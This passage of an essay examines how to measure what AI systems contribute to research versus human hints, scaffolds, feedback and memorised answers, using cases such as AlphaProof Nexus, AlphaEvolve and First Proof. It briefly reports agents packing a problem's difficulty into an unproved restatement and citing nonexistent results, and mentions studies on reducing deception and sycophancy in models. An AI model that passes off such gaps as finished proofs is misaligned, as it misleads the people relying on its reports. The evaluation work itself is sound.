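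Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes an experiment in which the agents had no internet access. The company ran 153 attempts with 18 models. Each agent began with code that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human entry reportedly needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726. By the same formula as before, it recovered (3,290 − 2,726)/(3,290 − 2,600), or about 82%, of the human improvement. Claude Opus 5 recovered 54% and GPT-5.5 recovered 8%.

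GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps when it could read human submissions and 3,234 when it could not. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the submissions, because the earlier effort, which had access to them, lasted about two weeks and built on previous sessions, while GPT-5.5's best unaided run lasted about a day. A proper test would give both agents the same amount of time.

The 82% comes from the best run of the best model, after almost nine days. The same model had recovered about 41% after 24 hours. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The successful ingredients resembled published ones, so the agents may have remembered some of them from training. The agents also knew that a better method existed, though not what it was, which gave them the same kind of encouragement that the rumour of 1 September gave OpenAI's staff.

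An agent with no hints and no internet can now recover most of a long series of human improvements, at least when it has a clear score to work towards and more than a week to work. In 2025 the unaided agents recovered, on average, less than a fifth of a single improvement in runs of at most 20 hours. The tests differ too much to measure the progress precisely, but the differences seem unlikely to explain all of it.

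The instructions for these runs also accidentally overstated how much results vary from one training run to the next. An agent needs to know this variation to tell real improvements from luck. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured it themselves instead of trusting the figure they were given. These runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking, perhaps because the better models were more careful in general. The error tested whether agents would check what people told them, an ability that correct instructions would not have revealed.

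### A warm-up problem from black-hole physics

Hints in real research are often less explicit than pseudocode. In one case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation from black hole physics, meaning the transformations that turn one solution into another. The researchers already knew these symmetries. GPT-5 Pro failed to find them when given only the equation, but found them quickly after working on a closely related, simpler problem.

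The warm-up problem didn't state any part of the answer, but choosing it passed on some knowledge of the answer, because a person who knows the answer also knows which simpler problem has the same structure. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* suggests that the easier case helped the model retrieve or recognise a pattern that it could then extend to the harder one. That would make the warm-up a strong hint, though a reader of the transcript might not notice it.

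One failure followed by one success is weak evidence, though. If the model could solve the problem half the time regardless of what came before, it would fail the cold attempt and succeed on the warm one a quarter of the time. Repeating both conditions would settle this with fairly little effort.

Two more conditions would be useful. In some runs, the model could start with an unrelated physics problem, to check whether any warm-up helps. In others, it could be told to solve a simpler version first, without being told which one. If this general instruction worked as well as the problem the physicist chose, a script could replace the physicist; if not, the value came from the physicist's choice of problem.

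### How much framing does AlphaEvolve need?

Other systems need people to prepare every problem. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write and revise programs that construct mathematical objects, and an automatic scorer rates the results. It suits problems where a number measures how good an object is, such as the constant in an inequality. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao and three colleagues describe using it on a large collection of problems. They report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and that they did not need extensive expert supervision for each one.

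We can't tell from the number of hours spent on preparation how much it contributed. A few hours is very little compared with the time a mathematician might spend on such a problem, but it is plenty of time to decide what the scorer should reward and to write some good advice into the prompt.

An ablation can remove expert advice but not the scorer, because without it AlphaEvolve would have no score to improve. Testers could first give the system only the problem and the scorer, then add a general remark about strategy, and finally add an expert's suggestion for the construction. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives some reason to expect that the remark about strategy would add little, since the system often finds its own specialised search methods for different stages of a problem. A suggestion about the construction could help more, especially if the known examples all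 look alike and the best one looks different.

The speedrun agents had a similar advantage, because people had already chosen a worthwhile problem and reduced it to a single number. Most hint ablations leave this part of the framing in place, since the runs would otherwise be hard to compare. The wording alone can matter a great deal, as Aletheia's misreadings of Erdős's questions showed.

### Assigned research directions

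Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents do better research when they start from an assigned direction, and reached different conclusions.

The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, looked at how to train a strong model with only a weaker, less accurate model to supervise it. It used a scale much like the speedrunning benchmark's, where a method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each given a different research direction to start from, reached 0.97 in five days.

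Nine agents without assigned directions made slower progress and finished with a lower score. They soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. Assigned directions spread the agents across more approaches, so they were less likely to miss a good one.

The directions were deliberately vague. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with those. Many of the ideas were variations on one theme. Others sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted time. This finding comes from development logs, not a full-scale test, but it fits the speedrun results. A detailed hint can hurt if it keeps the agent from making a better decision of its own.

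The nine agents in each condition shared their findings and code throughout, so each team is closer to a single run than to nine independent ones. The difference between conditions might be smaller or larger with another pair of teams.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more runs. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in smaller models. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each published on at least one of the faults. In 30 runs, the agents began with one of these ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own. An agent with a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

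This could mean that the agents no longer need researchers to suggest a direction, or that these particular ideas were not very good. On three of the seven faults that the researchers addressed, none of their ideas both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. For deception, Anthropic reports that the human methods closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the agents closed 85%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and never got to see results and revise their methods. But the agents received the ideas in that same unrevised state, so ideas that a researcher had tested and improved for a month might have helped more.

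Chen and colleagues also point out that they did not test whether human ideas help at all, because every agent in the comparison could read a survey of published research, which is full of human ideas. When they removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so even the nine-point drop could be chance. If the drop is real, the agents still relied heavily on human research and could do without a human only for the last step of picking an idea from it.

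It is unclear why directions helped in April and not in August. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human directions in August, and that didn't help, so the explanation is probably not just that the April directions spread a team out while most of the August comparison concerned single ideas. The August agents did tend to choose similar methods (98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique), but those that explored more widely did not score higher. Perhaps the newer model is better at recovering from a narrow start, or the August problems had one good approach that everyone could find in the literature. Running Opus 4.8 on the April problem, with and without directions, would help to separate these explanations.

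### Which hints are worth removing first?

A hint seems to matter most when it contains something the system can use but would not have come up with on its own. The pseudocode met both conditions for o3-mini, and the warm-up problem may have done so for GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't use the speedrun hints. The August agents could use the researchers' ideas, but apparently already had equally good ones.

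Before paying for long runs, testers can check whether a hint is likely to matter. They could ask the system 50 times, without the hint, to list the approaches it would try. If the hinted approach appears on most of the lists, removing the hint will probably make little difference. If it never appears, the hint is a good candidate for a full ablation. Testers should also give the system the hint and a small piece of the task to make sure it can follow the hint. Otherwise they may pay for a full ablation that shows no effect only because the system couldn't use the hint.

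The answers will change as models improve. In 2025, o3-mini needed someone to spell out the change to the code, but by August 2026 an experienced researcher's idea made no measurable difference to Opus 4.8. The tasks were different, so this shows the trend only roughly, but it is a good reason not to assume that newer models will need the same hints as their predecessors.

Of the inputs to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the Euler solution looks like the best one to remove first. It was a worked answer to a simpler problem of the same kind, like the warm-up in the black-hole case, and the agents were clearly able to use it.

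## What happens when the scaffold and the feedback are taken away?

A system that starts without hints may still get help later from its scaffold, from feedback on its partial work, and from whoever picks its best output. Testers can remove each of these too, but first they have to decide whether a scaffold counts as human input.

### When does a scaffold count as human input?

A scaffold counts as human help with a particular theorem only if it contains something specific to that problem. People write scaffolds, but they also design and train the models, and nobody counts that as such help. Testers can usually decide by checking whether the builders finished the scaffold before anyone chose the problem and whether it works on other problems without changes. If both are true, they can reasonably treat the scaffold as part of the AI system. Otherwise, the problem-specific parts are human input,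 and an unaided run should leave them out.

Epoch AI, a research group, runs an agent on 68 open conjectures. The agent passes the test easily because it has only general tools and gets the same $300 and 72 hours for every conjecture. The way OpenAI merged insights during the Navier–Stokes effort fails because staff wrote the follow-up prompts after seeing what the agents had found. A merging script would have passed if OpenAI had written it beforehand and it also worked on other problems.

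Many scaffolds are a mixture. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that looks for proofs in Lean. The system is general, but users can add background knowledge about a problem and mark which parts of a file the agent may change. In a project on an optimisation algorithm, the team decided that the algorithm's learning schedule was worth changing and marked it, and the agent found a new schedule that allowed a stronger guarantee. The two questions are therefore best asked about each part of a scaffold separately. Publishing the scaffold, as Adamczewski and Bloom do with theirs, lets outsiders ask them too.

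By this test, even encouragement can be part of a scaffold. The standard prompt for the simplest Nexus agent includes the story of George Dantzig, who solved two famous problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The model gets this story on every problem, whereas Jarred Sumner typed his "keep going" messages to Claude during one run.

### Four agents on nine Erdős problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues built and compared four versions of Nexus. In the basic agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, Lean's compiler reports any errors, and the model tries again. If a session ends without a complete proof, the model leaves notes in the file for the next one. A second version can also send individual steps to AlphaProof, a separate system trained to prove theorems in Lean. A third has no AlphaProof but keeps a shared pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks these so the agent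 can continue from the promising ones. The full agent has both AlphaProof and the pool.

The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The team then tried all four agents on those nine problems. The table covers the four problems on which the agents differed most and shows how often a group of ten subagents found a proof. On the other five, every agent succeeded at least 90% of the time.

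| Erdős problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With shared pool | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The basic agent solved all nine problems at least once, so none of them required the full agent's extra components, which mainly affected cost. The full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simpler ones on problems 125 and 138, but roughly twice as much on the others. These figures exclude AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem. That addition makes the full agent an even worse value on the cheapest problem, where a proof cost under $25 on average without AlphaProof. At the high end, some agents cost around $1,000 per proof.

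So the scaffold made the agent more efficient, but there is no sign that it let the agent solve problems the basic agent couldn't. With a limited budget, though, these two effects are hard to separate. On problem 125, only one of the basic agent's ten groups succeeded, which probably means about one success in 100 individual attempts. On a problem where each attempt was ten times less likely to succeed, 100 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, and most readers would conclude that the basic agent couldn't solve it. A more efficient agent might solve it for the same money.

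The choice of problems also affects the comparison. The full agent had already solved all nine, which should have favored it. Yet on problem 152 it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while eight of the basic agent's ten groups succeeded. The basic agent might well solve some of the 344 problems on which the full agent failed.

Problem 125 also shows how removing one part at a time can mislead. Adding only the shared pool to the basic agent lowered its success rate from 10% to zero, and adding only AlphaProof raised it to 20%, but adding both raised it to 50%. With ten trials of each, some of this is surely noise. If the pattern is real, the pool would look useless when added to the basic agent but essential when removed from the full one.

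The strong model was essential. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with either of two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The team chose the elaborate agent for the main run because simple agents were still doing poorly on competition problems when it planned the project. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the basic agent's later success to better language models and the compiler's feedback.

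All four agents had feedback from Lean, so none was tested without it. The feedback was probably important. In a sample of failures, the full agent often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that restated the problem, even when the prompt warned against this. It also relied on "established" results that didn't exist. Without Lean, a person would have had to catch these errors.

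### A simpler agent with newer models

Newer models seem to need elaborate scaffolds even less. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reused 492 conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues had collected from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of them, or 9%. With a simple agent and at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. The average cost per success was similar in the two projects, at about $10 or less.

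The models changed along with the scaffold, so this isn't a clean ablation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model that Nexus used. Running Opus 4.8 inside Nexus would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

The finding that neither subagents nor a library of papers improved accuracy comes from a cleaner comparison in the same benchmark. Three models tried a random 100 of the conjectures with three versions of the agent: the basic agent, one with subagents and a persistent memory, and the basic agent with the library. Spending was limited to $200 per conjecture. Two of the models resolved between 36% and 41% of the conjectures whichever version they used, and the third resolved 28% or 29%. The standard error on each figure is up to five percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. Spending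 made a clearer difference, with the share of conjectures resolved rising by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase.

The library might matter more on other problems. There may have been little to look up for these conjectures, since most have probably received little attention, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the underlying sequence. The library's papers also stop in 2022, so the models may well have learned much of their content in training. On Navier–Stokes, by contrast, agents without access to the literature would have had to remember or invent the layered method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

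### Search methods and the people who set them up

A scaffold may work well because of what people put into it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system that, like AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write and improve programs, and it has dozens of settings. One of the simpler methods samples many programs from the model independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully and has it write more.

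Gideoni and colleagues compared the methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the version with earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve's elaborate search had no clear advantage overall, although the ranking on any single problem could easily change because they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

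Human knowledge in the prompt may have made more difference. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes the best known sum, a hint to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and a recommended software package. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained very little expert knowledge. Six runs are too few to show how large the effect is. The standard prompt is clearly problem-specific, though, so it would have to be removed for an unaided run, while the rest of ShinkaEvolve could stay.

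How people set up the search mattered even more on another problem, which was to make a bound in an "uncertainty inequality" as small as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and more easily. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as the earlier searches had.

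An ablation that only replaced one search method with another would have shown no difference here and missed the main human contribution, which was choosing the formulation. A better test would leave that choice to the AI. The Gemini 2.5 models in these experiments date from 2025, and a current model might choose fairly well.

One of the nine problems, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, fits the pattern less neatly. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, while none of the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, but nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which of these made the difference. Gideoni and colleagues recommend that anyone announcing a discovery disclose the search setup and expert knowledge behind it.

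### How much can a reply tell the system?

Counting bits gives a rough comparison of how much information a person's reply, an automatic checker's verdict and the choice of one output among many can carry. One bit answers a yes-or-no question, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. A checker that only accepts or rejects a proof supplies at most one bit per attempt. Choosing one of 16 outputs supplies at most four bits, because $2^4 = 16$. Someone who writes 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can supply up to about 200 bits.

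Even four bits can help enormously. Suppose a system has a success rate per run of 10%, and a person looks through 16 independent runs and can recognise a correct result. The chance that at least one run succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

The person will therefore have a correct output to publish 81% of the time, so anyone who saw only the published output would think the system was about eight times as reliable as it is.

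If Lean can check the outputs, a script can choose among them, and the 81% is a fair measure of what the AI can do with 16 runs. For proofs in ordinary prose, a mathematician has to choose, as happened when OpenAI picked among its First Proof attempts. A tester could replace the mathematician with an AI judge, or have the system submit one output without seeing any verdict.

Selection works less well when the evaluation is unreliable. In another experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, several search methods designed scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions, and each kept the scaffold that scored best on a small set of questions. The scores were so noisy that the choice depended heavily on luck. The chosen scaffolds scored over ten percentage points lower on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five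 points and scored higher than the scaffolds on the new questions.

Counting bits also limits how much a short message can be worth. If a person sends one of 16 possible messages, a system that picked a message at random would pick the same one a sixteenth of the time. More generally, if the success rate is $p_1$ with $k$ bits of help, a system that guesses the help will have a success rate $p_0$ of at least

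$$p_0 \ge \frac{p_1}{2^k}.$$

With a reliable checker, the system could also try every possible $k$-bit message, using up to $2^k$ times the resources. OpenAI chose from a short list when it moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems. If the list had eight problems, the choice carried at most three bits, and OpenAI could have avoided it by giving each problem the resources it gave Navier–Stokes, using up to eight times as much in total. But no budget could cover every possible 200-bit reply. Many replies may be equally useful, so the system might not have to guess the exact words, but it could still need an enormous number of tries.

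The source of the information matters as well as the amount. An agent that submits 1,000 drafts to Lean can get at least 1,000 bits back, and considerably more from the error messages. But the compiler can only point out what is wrong with a draft, whereas a mathematician who knows or suspects the answer can steer the system towards it.

AlphaProof Nexus's work on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list shows how much human input can enter partway through. The problem asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved a version for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't solve that version at first, but a numerical search found a possible counterexample. The team wrote a new Lean statement asking whether the counterexample worked, and the agent proved that it did. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this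 last step autonomous, which is fair, but the statement the agent was given already included the counterexample.

Testers could vary how much feedback they give, as with hints. After a faulty proof, the system might get no reply in some runs, and in others be told only that the proof was wrong, where the first error was, or why that step failed. Ernest Ryu's work with ChatGPT would be a good candidate for this test because he repeatedly picked out the correct parts of its proofs. If a second model could do that checking equally well, a better scaffold could replace the expert.

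### Replacing the person in one stage

Some human jobs can't simply be removed. If nobody decides which experiment to run next, the research stops, and a tester learns nothing about how good the person's decisions were. The tester can instead give the job to an AI and keep everything else the same.

Jaffe and Sherburn did this for experiment design in *TasteVal* (2026). They wrote eight new AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. In each, a "Researcher" decides what experiments to run and interprets the results, while a "Coder" writes and runs the code. The Researcher can be a person or a model. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told which kind of Researcher it is working for. Every Researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

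Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt at each as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A model's score is its "compute multiplier". If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It is probably better than the best expert at this stage of the work, but it's unclear by how much. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, so replacing the experts with AI would have gone very badly three years earlier.

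Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder could have put models at a disadvantage, because a model that writes its own code gets more information about what happens. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with the split, so the division seems to have made little difference. They did not report a similar check with a different Coder. Opus 5.5 and the Coder are both Claude models, so they might interpret each other's descriptions unusually well. Using a Coder from another company would help to test this.

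On four of the tasks, they also removed some of the automatic feedback by hiding the scoring rule and the scores that the Researcher normally sees during a run. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance. In almost every run, the models made their own tests to replace the missing scores. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data for testing, and the results often predicted the final score badly. The experts in the comparison had worked with the scores, so nobody knows whether people would have coped better without them.

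The swap covers only one stage. People still chose the tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose ones with quick, clear scoring. Success on these tasks didn't require much originality. None of the 540 final model submissions sampled contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined existing methods.

Choosing what to work on may be harder to hand over to a model. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. This measures whether models share researchers' preferences, but the researchers could be wrong about which proposals would turn out better.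 A proper test of replacing people's choices with a model's would require carrying out the proposals chosen by each and comparing the results.

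## How can one tell rediscovery from recall?

A system that has memorised a proof can reproduce it without human help, so a successful unaided run is weaker evidence of rediscovery when the system is more likely to have seen the proof.

Call that chance $q$, and suppose the system succeeds with probability $r$ if it has seen the answer and $s$ if it hasn't. After a successful run, the chance that it had not seen the answer is

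$$P(\text{not seen}\mid\text{success})=\frac{(1-q)\,s}{q\,r+(1-q)\,s}.$$

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of reproducing a result it saw in training ($r=0.9$) and a 10% chance of reproducing one it didn't ($s=0.1$). If the probability $q$ that it saw the result is 5%, there is a 68% chance that a success is a rediscovery, which is decent evidence that the system found the answer itself. If $q$ is 90%, that chance is about 1%. Publication raises $q$, because later models train on the paper and on the news stories, lecture notes and forum threads that follow it. Failures remain much more informative after publication, because a system that can't produce a proof it has probably read is unlikely to have found that proof alone.

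### How answers leak, and how to catch them

Known answers most familiarly reach a model through its training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks that the industry had relied on to compare models since August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and leakage through training, and discusses contamination in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

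A model's developer can search the training data for the result. Outsiders can ask the model to continue a passage from the paper. They can also change a detail of the problem so that the correct answer changes, and a model that still gives the old answer is probably remembering it. These checks can miss an idea that the model absorbed from a paraphrase. A result can also enter the training data before publication if a researcher discusses unfinished work with a chatbot whose maker trains on conversations, which is the worry about Codex in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

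Live search is easier to monitor because it leaves a log. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents judged proofs whose expert reviews were already online. The testers allowed web search but blocked GitHub and the site that hosted the reviews, then audited the list of sites the agents had visited. The audit is the more important precaution, since a blocklist covers only the copies that the testers know about.

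The prompt can also give away part of an answer. One problem from First Proof, a set of research problems with unpublished solutions, asks for a proof that a certain lower limit is $\sqrt{3}$, so the system doesn't have to find the number. Another asks whether a certain kind of structure exists. It does, but one of the four systems tested spent its attempt trying to prove that it doesn't. Testers can measure what the wording gives away by replacing "prove that the limit is $\sqrt{3}$" with "find the limit" and running the system again.

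Background documents need the same care. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes testing a system on First Proof problems after their solutions had been released. The official report included a statement from each problem's contributors that could reveal the intended answer, so the testers removed those statements from the input.

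Earlier partial results are the hardest route to judge, because nearly all research builds on published work. A result can be unpublished even though its main idea has been in print for years. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof derives from a human theory in this way, and describes a much stricter "AlphaZero Test". A system would get only the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to decide whether it is true. People would fail this test too, since even Pierre Deligne, who proved the conjecture in the 1970s, relied on decades of other mathematicians' theory. It is more useful to have a specialist write down, before the run, which published result comes closest to the answer and what is still missing.

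Someone who knows the solution can leak information about it through their choice of which definitions to include in the prompt and which step of a long argument to set as a self-contained problem. A person who hasn't seen the solution could write the prompt, but someone who knows it would still have to check that the problem makes sense.

### The AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question that his team had spent years answering, before they had published the answer. They had studied cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the shell that carries the DNA, but needs a phage's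 tail to get into a new cell. The question was why identical cf-PICIs turn up in different species when most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria. Penadés's team had found that the capsids can attach to tails from different phages, and that each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria.

The co-scientist ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses after about two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

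The prompt consisted of a page of background, two published papers and a question. One paper reported the discovery of cf-PICIs, and the other described a way to find such elements in bacterial genomes. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), the research goal was to find "a specific and novel molecular mechanism" and to explain why cf-PICIs, "but not other types of PICIs or satellites", occur so easily in different species. This wording doesn't contain the answer, but it indicates that there is a single mechanism to find and points towards whatever sets cf-PICIs apart from their relatives, mainly that they build their own capsids.

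The more serious objection concerns the 2023 paper in which Penadés's team reported discovering cf-PICIs. New Scientist pointed out that this paper already described the elements as taking tails from phages. At the time, the team thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that capsids could also pick up tails outside the cell, including tails from phages of other species. Penadés accepted that all the pieces had already been published, but replied that the system had put them together.

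That description seems fair. The answer had not leaked, but the system only had to drop one assumption to reach it, though it had to notice the assumption first. Penadés's team had read the same papers and still took years, although they spent much of that time on experiments that the co-scientist didn't have to do.

The team also tried other language models on the problem and reported that none of them found the mechanism. This is some evidence that the 2023 paper did not make the answer obvious. But the co-scientist generates and compares many ideas, so a fair comparison would give every model the same documents and a similar number of attempts. Some of the co-scientist's ideas were wrong, including one that its own reviewing agent assessed favourably. It proposed that cf-PICIs spread partly inside vesicles, small bubbles that some bacteria shed, with no tail involved.

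An ablation could measure how much the 2023 paper contributed. Some runs would get both papers, others the 2023 paper with every mention of tails deleted, and the rest only the question. Search would have to be off so the agents couldn't fetch the paper themselves. The experiment would also need the Gemini version from early 2025, because the mechanism is now public.

### A bound that was already out of date

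In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck announced that GPT-5 Pro had improved a result in convex optimisation. A better version was already public, so copying initially seems the most likely explanation.

The result concerns gradient descent, a method that looks for the minimum of a function $f$ by repeatedly stepping downhill:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\nabla f(x_k).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $f$ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. For any $\eta$ below $2/L$, the value of $f$ never rises from one step to the next. Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir asked when the decrease in $f$ per step also never grows, so that a plot of $f(x_k)$ against $k$ is convex. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they proved that this holds for $\eta\le 1/L$ and gave counterexamples for $\eta$ between $1.75/L$ and $2/L$, which left the range in between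 open.

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version and asked it to do better. The model proved the property for step sizes up to $1.5/L$. But the paper's second version, with an additional author, had already reached $1.75/L$ in April and closed the gap. Bubeck acknowledged this when he announced the result.

The bound was not new, but GPT-5 Pro probably didn't copy it. If it had found the second version, it probably wouldn't have stopped at $1.5/L$. Its proof also differed from the one in that version and looked more like an extension of the original argument. OpenAI gives GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, before either version existed, so the main possibility left to rule out is live search, and a log of the session would show whether that happened.

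The prompt gave substantial help, though. It supplied a proof to extend, and the counterexamples showed exactly how far an extension could go. Ernest Ryu, the optimisation theorist who later worked with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old question, judged that an experienced PhD student could have found the new proof in a few hours. A rerun without the paper would have been a much harder test, because the system would also have had to find the starting proof.

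### Seven hundred problems listed as open

Leakage is harder to judge when nobody knows whether an answer exists. In December 2025, Aletheia was run on all 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's online database then listed as open. In practice, "open" there means roughly that at least one mathematician had searched for a solution and found none. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 212 candidate answers as follows.

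| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Aletheia found a solution in the literature | 5 |
| Aletheia solved it, and people later found an earlier solution | 4 |
| Apparently new solution to part of the problem | 2 |
| Apparently new solution to the whole problem | 2 |

For five of the nine answers already in print, Aletheia openly cited the existing solution. Finding those solutions is useful, but it tests the model's ability to search. The other four are harder to judge. The team found no sign in the reasoning logs that Aletheia had taken those solutions directly from the papers, but it could still have absorbed them in training or from an intermediate source, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The logs show what the model looked up and wrote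 while reasoning, but they can't show where an idea first came from.

The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team found earlier work that had already solved the problems. No solution was dropped because its proof was wrong. Searching the literature took longer than checking the mathematics. One answer was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowing that it solved an Erdős problem. The team thinks someone may also have found the four remaining solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, so four is an upper limit. Lean wouldn't have helped, because it can confirm that a proof is right but not that it is new.

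Autonomous systems can now do some of this searching themselves. On 26 October 2026 researchers gave an agent a $30 budget and told it to find an open problem and improve on the best known result without human intervention. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that the agent was on course to claim a new record, beating a previous best of 215, when its built-in audit found that the object was already public. The agent had checked papers but not leaderboards, where competitors had pushed the record from 216 to 223 in five weeks.

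People who build tests also mistake solved problems for open ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems that includes a rediscovery test, dropped one problem after a second review found the answer in the literature. It also moved four problems from the open list to the rediscovery test because somebody had solved them in 2026.

### First Proof and withheld results

The main remedy is to test the system on a withheld result, one that researchers have proved but not yet published. Whoever sets the test can then be fairly sure that the full proof is not in the training data or on the web, and knows that the problem is solvable.

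First Proof has run three such tests on research mathematics. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe the idea and the first ten problems in *First Proof*. Most of the problems were lemmas (intermediate results needed for a larger theorem) from papers the eleven organisers were still writing. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The organisers posted the problems with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the key on 13 February. AI systems could search the internet freely, since there was supposedly no answer to find.

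The organisers tried roughly 20 candidate problems on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand, partly to see whether the models knew of earlier solutions. They switched off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. The conversations contained the questions but not the answers, so the risk of a leak was probably small. It would have been larger if a model had produced a good proof and its maker had kept it.

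#### The first batch and the problem of autonomy

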